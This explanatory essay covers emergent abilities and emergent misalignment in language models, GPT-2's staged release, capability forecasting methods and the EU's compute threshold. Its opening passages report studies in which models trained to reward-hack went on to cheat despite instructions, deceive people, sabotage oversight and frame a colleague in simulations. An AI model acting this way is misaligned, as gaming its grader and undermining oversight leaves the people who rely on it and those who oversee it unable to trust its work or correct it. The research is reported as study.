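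Other researchers have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. In one version, they described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them, but most learned to cheat anyway. The models became misaligned much less reliably than they learned to cheat. The four worst from this version had average misalignment rates between 4.0% and 6.4% across several tests.

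In another version, the models learned about the cheats from made-up documents before the coding tasks began. One with 7 billion parameters averaged 12.8%, mostly because of a single test in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. On questions from Betley and colleagues, its rate was 2.5%. Calling this model "emergently misaligned" is accurate but hides how much its behaviour varied between tests.

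Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, found a still narrower pattern in a large Anthropic model. They trained it on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on, and it then committed far more serious misconduct in simulations. But it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader to satisfy or where misconduct would not raise its score. A model that will do almost anything for a high score has a different problem from one that tells a stranger to rob a bank, and developers would need different tests to find each problem.

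### One word or several?

There is a case for keeping "emergent" as a shared term. GPT-2's French, GPT-3's arithmetic and GPT-4o's misalignment all raise the question of what training produces besides what the developers were aiming for, and a common name helps researchers find one another's work. The word is also useful when someone has just noticed an odd behaviour in one model and can't yet know whether it depends on scale or appeared abruptly. "Emergent" can mark that ignorance, much as Lewes used it for water until someone found a formula for how water forms from its elements.

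The word "emergent" causes trouble when people keep using it for behaviour they have since learned to explain. A reader who knows the 2022 definition may assume that emergent misalignment comes from making models bigger, and that small models are therefore safe. Krakauer and colleagues argue that familiar words such as "learning", "inference" and "compression" already describe most of what AI researchers call emergent.

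Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, group emergent abilities and emergent misalignment together as "behavioral shifts". If $B(M_t)$ is the score of version $t$ of a model on some measure of behaviour, a shift has occurred when

$$|B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1})| > \varepsilon_B$$

where $\varepsilon_B$ is a threshold that depends on the measure and its use. In their example, the threshold is 10 percentage points. One version of a medical chatbot correctly tells users to seek urgent help 90% of the time and the next does so only 20% of the time, so the behaviour has shifted.

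This definition is clearer than "emergent", and an auditor could check it. But the result depends on how often someone measures. If the chatbot lost nine points in each of three updates and was measured after each one, it would fall from 90% to 63% without undergoing a shift. The definition also doesn't distinguish an improvement that developers worked towards for months from one that surprised them, so it can't replace "untrained" or "unforeseen".

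It is probably too late to rename emergent misalignment, and "emergent" does little harm as the name of a research area. The word is less useful for reporting a result. "GPT-2 could translate some French, although OpenAI had tried to remove French pages from its training data" is longer than "translation emerged in GPT-2", but it is a claim readers can check.

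## How do developers and governments deal with abilities they did not foresee?

When OpenAI held back most of GPT-2 in February 2019, it was worried about the model's ability to write fluent fake text, which it had already seen. Worry about undiscovered abilities became a policy argument about three years later. Researchers have since tried to forecast large models' abilities by testing smaller ones, with some success in predicting scores on particular tests. The European Union has tied legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model.

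### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of its four GPT-2 models, a paper, and code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the WebText data because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news stories, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. It also mentioned "other applications we can’t yet anticipate", meaning new uses for convincing text rather than skills that might suddenly appear in a bigger model.

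OpenAI knew that other groups could build their own copies, but it hoped that fewer would do so at first and that researchers would use the time to discuss what they should publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong.

OpenAI's review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), calls the approach staged release. A developer publishes larger and larger models and studies the risks and benefits between releases. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May 2019, the 774-million-parameter model in August and the full GPT-2 in November.

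Outside researchers ran tests in the meantime. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

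OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the largest model's text. A few months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate for everyday use. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no cases of it. This is fairly reassuring about the smaller models, which had been public for months, but it is much weaker evidence about the full model, which only OpenAI and its partners had been able to use.

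Many researchers thought the exercise was overblown. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academics' reaction as largely negative. Some called GPT-2 nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of a popular neural network library, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. CSET reported that people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, because they wanted researchers to start agreeing on how to publish risky work, even if GPT-2 itself wasn't especially risky.

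Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, made a more careful case against OpenAI in a 2019 essay, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang thought governments should restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that the best defence against deceptive ones is for everyone to know about them. He argued that Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop did little harm because everyone knew. Another essay in the magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Both essays were about deception, and neither argument depended on whether GPT-2 had undiscovered abilities.

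The delay gave OpenAI only months of control. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Later developers had even less time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but the model's parameters leaked 12 days later. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors who find embarrassing flaws needn't fear losing access.

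Staged release works best for a risk that the developer can name and that grows gradually with model size. OpenAI's partners could measure how convincing the fake text was at one size and make a reasonable guess about the next. Releasing smaller models first gives no warning of an ability they lack entirely, and nobody will test a model of any size for an ability that nobody has thought of.

### Looking for abilities nobody asked about

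In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues based a policy argument on abilities that developers did not foresee. They cited AI Dungeon, whose players got a model meant for fantasy games to discuss any topic, and added an experiment on predicting crime. They chose crime prediction because they agreed with critics that nobody should use language models for it.

Ganguli and colleagues used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The data included each person's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending within two years, and whether they did reoffend. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of the defendants, with a few solved examples, and asked for predictions. They took the wording of the descriptions from an earlier study of people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

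The models became more accurate as they grew. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Its mistakes were also racially skewed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included it. The language model made this mistake less often than COMPAS did for both groups.

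A short prompt was enough to make a general-purpose model assess defendants, with a racial bias, although nobody had built it for that purpose. Its accuracy rose with model size towards the level of COMPAS, without a sudden jump. The researchers were looking for this ability, but a developer who tested only the model's intended uses would have missed it.

Ganguli and colleagues also argued that developers have strong reasons to deploy models before anyone has checked them thoroughly. A company can use scaling laws to estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be overall, so the investment looks fairly safe even if the company doesn't know which specific abilities the model will have.

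Most of their proposals would have more people look for unforeseen abilities. They wanted governments to subsidise computing power for academics, and pointed out that training a model like GPT-3 cost between one and ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider cost five billion. They wanted developers to employ red teams, people who attack a system to find its faults, and to publish their methods. Developers might also pay outsiders who found repeatable ways to break a model. Governments would monitor the abilities of systems already in use and support independent auditors.

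They also asked for tests that search for new abilities instead of measuring only known ones, and for a systematic study of jumps. In their experience, jumps happened on a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". They wanted to know whether there are warning signs before a jump. Their other proposals would be useful even if every ability improved smoothly.

### Forecasting a test score

OpenAI tried to predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's loss on OpenAI's own code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast extended the scaling laws, and the report calls it highly accurate.

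A forecast of GPT-4's coding ability was more ambitious. OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It fitted the formula

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\left(\text{pass rate}(C)\right)\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the left side is an average over a group of problems $P$. Suppose the pass rate on every problem in a group is 25%, and a hundredfold increase in computation halves the right side. The pass rate then rises to 50%, because −ln 0.5 is half of −ln 0.25. Another hundredfold increase would take it to 71%.

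OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported that its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report gives no figures for the prediction errors, and OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training computation, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

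The method could not forecast new abilities, only improvement in those that small models already had to a slight degree. To estimate a pass rate, OpenAI needed every small model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. Some trends also reversed. On one task, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

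*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method meant to detect such faint abilities more reliably. A model keeps attempting a question until it has produced $r$ correct answers, usually one or two. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. A model that needs 40,000 attempts to get two right answers has an estimated success rate of 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. The researchers stopped at about 100,000 attempts.

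Researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. In each series, they used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a curve either to the average score on a test or to each question separately. When a question was too hard for the small models, they used the loss on its correct answer as a guide.

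| Test | Actual score | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the question-by-question prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual score. The other errors in that column are about 3%, 2% and 19%. The 19% error was on the emoji test, the only one of these tests that the researchers describe as a standard example of an emergent ability.

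The forecasts didn't reach very far ahead either. The predicted model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit. Since the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, training it took roughly 2.6 times as much computation. OpenAI's forecast covered at least a thousandfold gap in computation.

Even with this finer measurement, some abilities didn't follow the expected curve. Hu and colleagues assumed that the success rate depends on the number of parameters $N$ as $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$, much as in Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of jumps. They tested models on eight tasks that require picking up unusual patterns from examples. On five, performance improved faster and faster compared with this formula. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so they couldn't classify the curve.

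Hu and colleagues showed that needing several steps would make progress on these tasks slow down, not speed up. If each step improves according to the formula at its own rate, the slowest-improving step eventually holds back the whole answer. They suggested instead that a model contains two or more circuits that can do the task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. Curves based on this assumption fitted the data well, but the researchers didn't look for the circuits or predict these scores in advance. If they are right, a forecast based on small models may describe a circuit that larger models no longer rely on.

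*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a better idea of how far such forecasts can reach. The researchers withheld the results of their model with the most training computation and predicted them from models trained with less. On the benchmark they tested, the forecasts were useful if those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted curves became unreliable.

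### Forecasts across many models

All these forecasts require a developer to train a series of similar models, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 models that other people had already trained. They collected the models' scores on eight standard tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, and found that three measures combining these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. One measure alone accounted for nearly 80%.

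They then assumed that a model's accuracy on some other task follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)}}$$

Here $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the model's combined measures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Within one family of models, each measure rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation, but some families get much more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

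To test this, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with the least computation and predicted the scores of the other 30. They tried four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, scores followed a smooth curve. Using models that did only slightly better than chance, they could often predict where the curve would start to climb. Their predictions had much smaller errors than predictions based on training computation.

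They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well. The newer models included Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than 400 times as much computation as any model in the usual fit. Publishing the curves before the test is a good guard against choosing a formula after seeing the results.

But the method uses the new model's own scores on the standard tests. Ruan and colleagues could predict how well Llama 3.1 405B would answer Persian questions once someone had measured its scores on MMLU and the others. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet would have to predict those scores first. The method is therefore most useful for estimating one ability of an existing model from its others. The researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent this way, using data from weaker models, but they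 checked their predictions on only two models, including GPT-4, for one test and on GPT-4 alone for the other.

Kearns objects that the most important combined measure is largely a stand-in for model size and that the measures fit the chosen tests too closely. Kearns's alternative separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on tests outside the original set better.

Fine-tuning can give a small model an ability that normally appears only in larger ones, as with LaMDA and eight-digit addition. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this effect. The researchers fine-tuned models on different amounts of data for a task. They assumed that performance stays flat until a model's original training loss falls below a threshold, then improves linearly. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold towards weaker models.

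They fitted a formula to this movement and extended it back to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate the loss at which a model could do the task from a few examples in its prompt. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Unlike OpenAI's method, this one can predict an ability that small models don't show at all when prompted. Berti and colleagues describe an approach that needs fewer resources, using simpler tests whose results correlate with the later ability.

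Any of these methods might have helped Ganguli and colleagues predict how well a larger model would assess defendants, but only if someone had first thought to test for that ability.

### A legal threshold

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is blunter and doesn't depend on naming an ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, test the model for weaknesses and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models that used less computation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access,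 and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

A threshold like this is based on the assumptions that more computation generally means more ability, and that the most capable models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has found. The scaling laws support the first assumption for a model's overall loss. The legislation doesn't depend on abilities appearing suddenly, and the threshold doesn't mark a known jump in ability. PaLM's largest version used about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a quarter of the threshold, so every ability on the 2022 list of emergent abilities had appeared below it. Llama 3.1 405B used roughly $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it.

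Computation is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins and nobody has to agree on a test. But it is a poor measure for comparing models from different developers, as Ruan and colleagues found. A developer with better data or methods can reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more capable models as methods improve. It also doesn't capture changes that need very little computation. Jan Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on only 6,000 examples of flawed code, which took a tiny amount of computation compared with the model's earlier training.

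### Average progress and particular abilities

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a broader measure of ability than any single test. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated that time horizons, mostly for software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longest was then about an hour. METR also noted that recent progress might be faster, in which case extending the long-run trend would underestimate future abilities.

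An accurate forecast of average progress would still leave a developer unsure about particular abilities. A model with a one-hour time horizon fails at about half the tasks of that length, but the time horizon doesn't show which ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the problem with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can tell when to take the wheel. Others fail in no obvious pattern. The paper argues that a predictable system is preferable to an equally good one whose failures nobody can anticipate.
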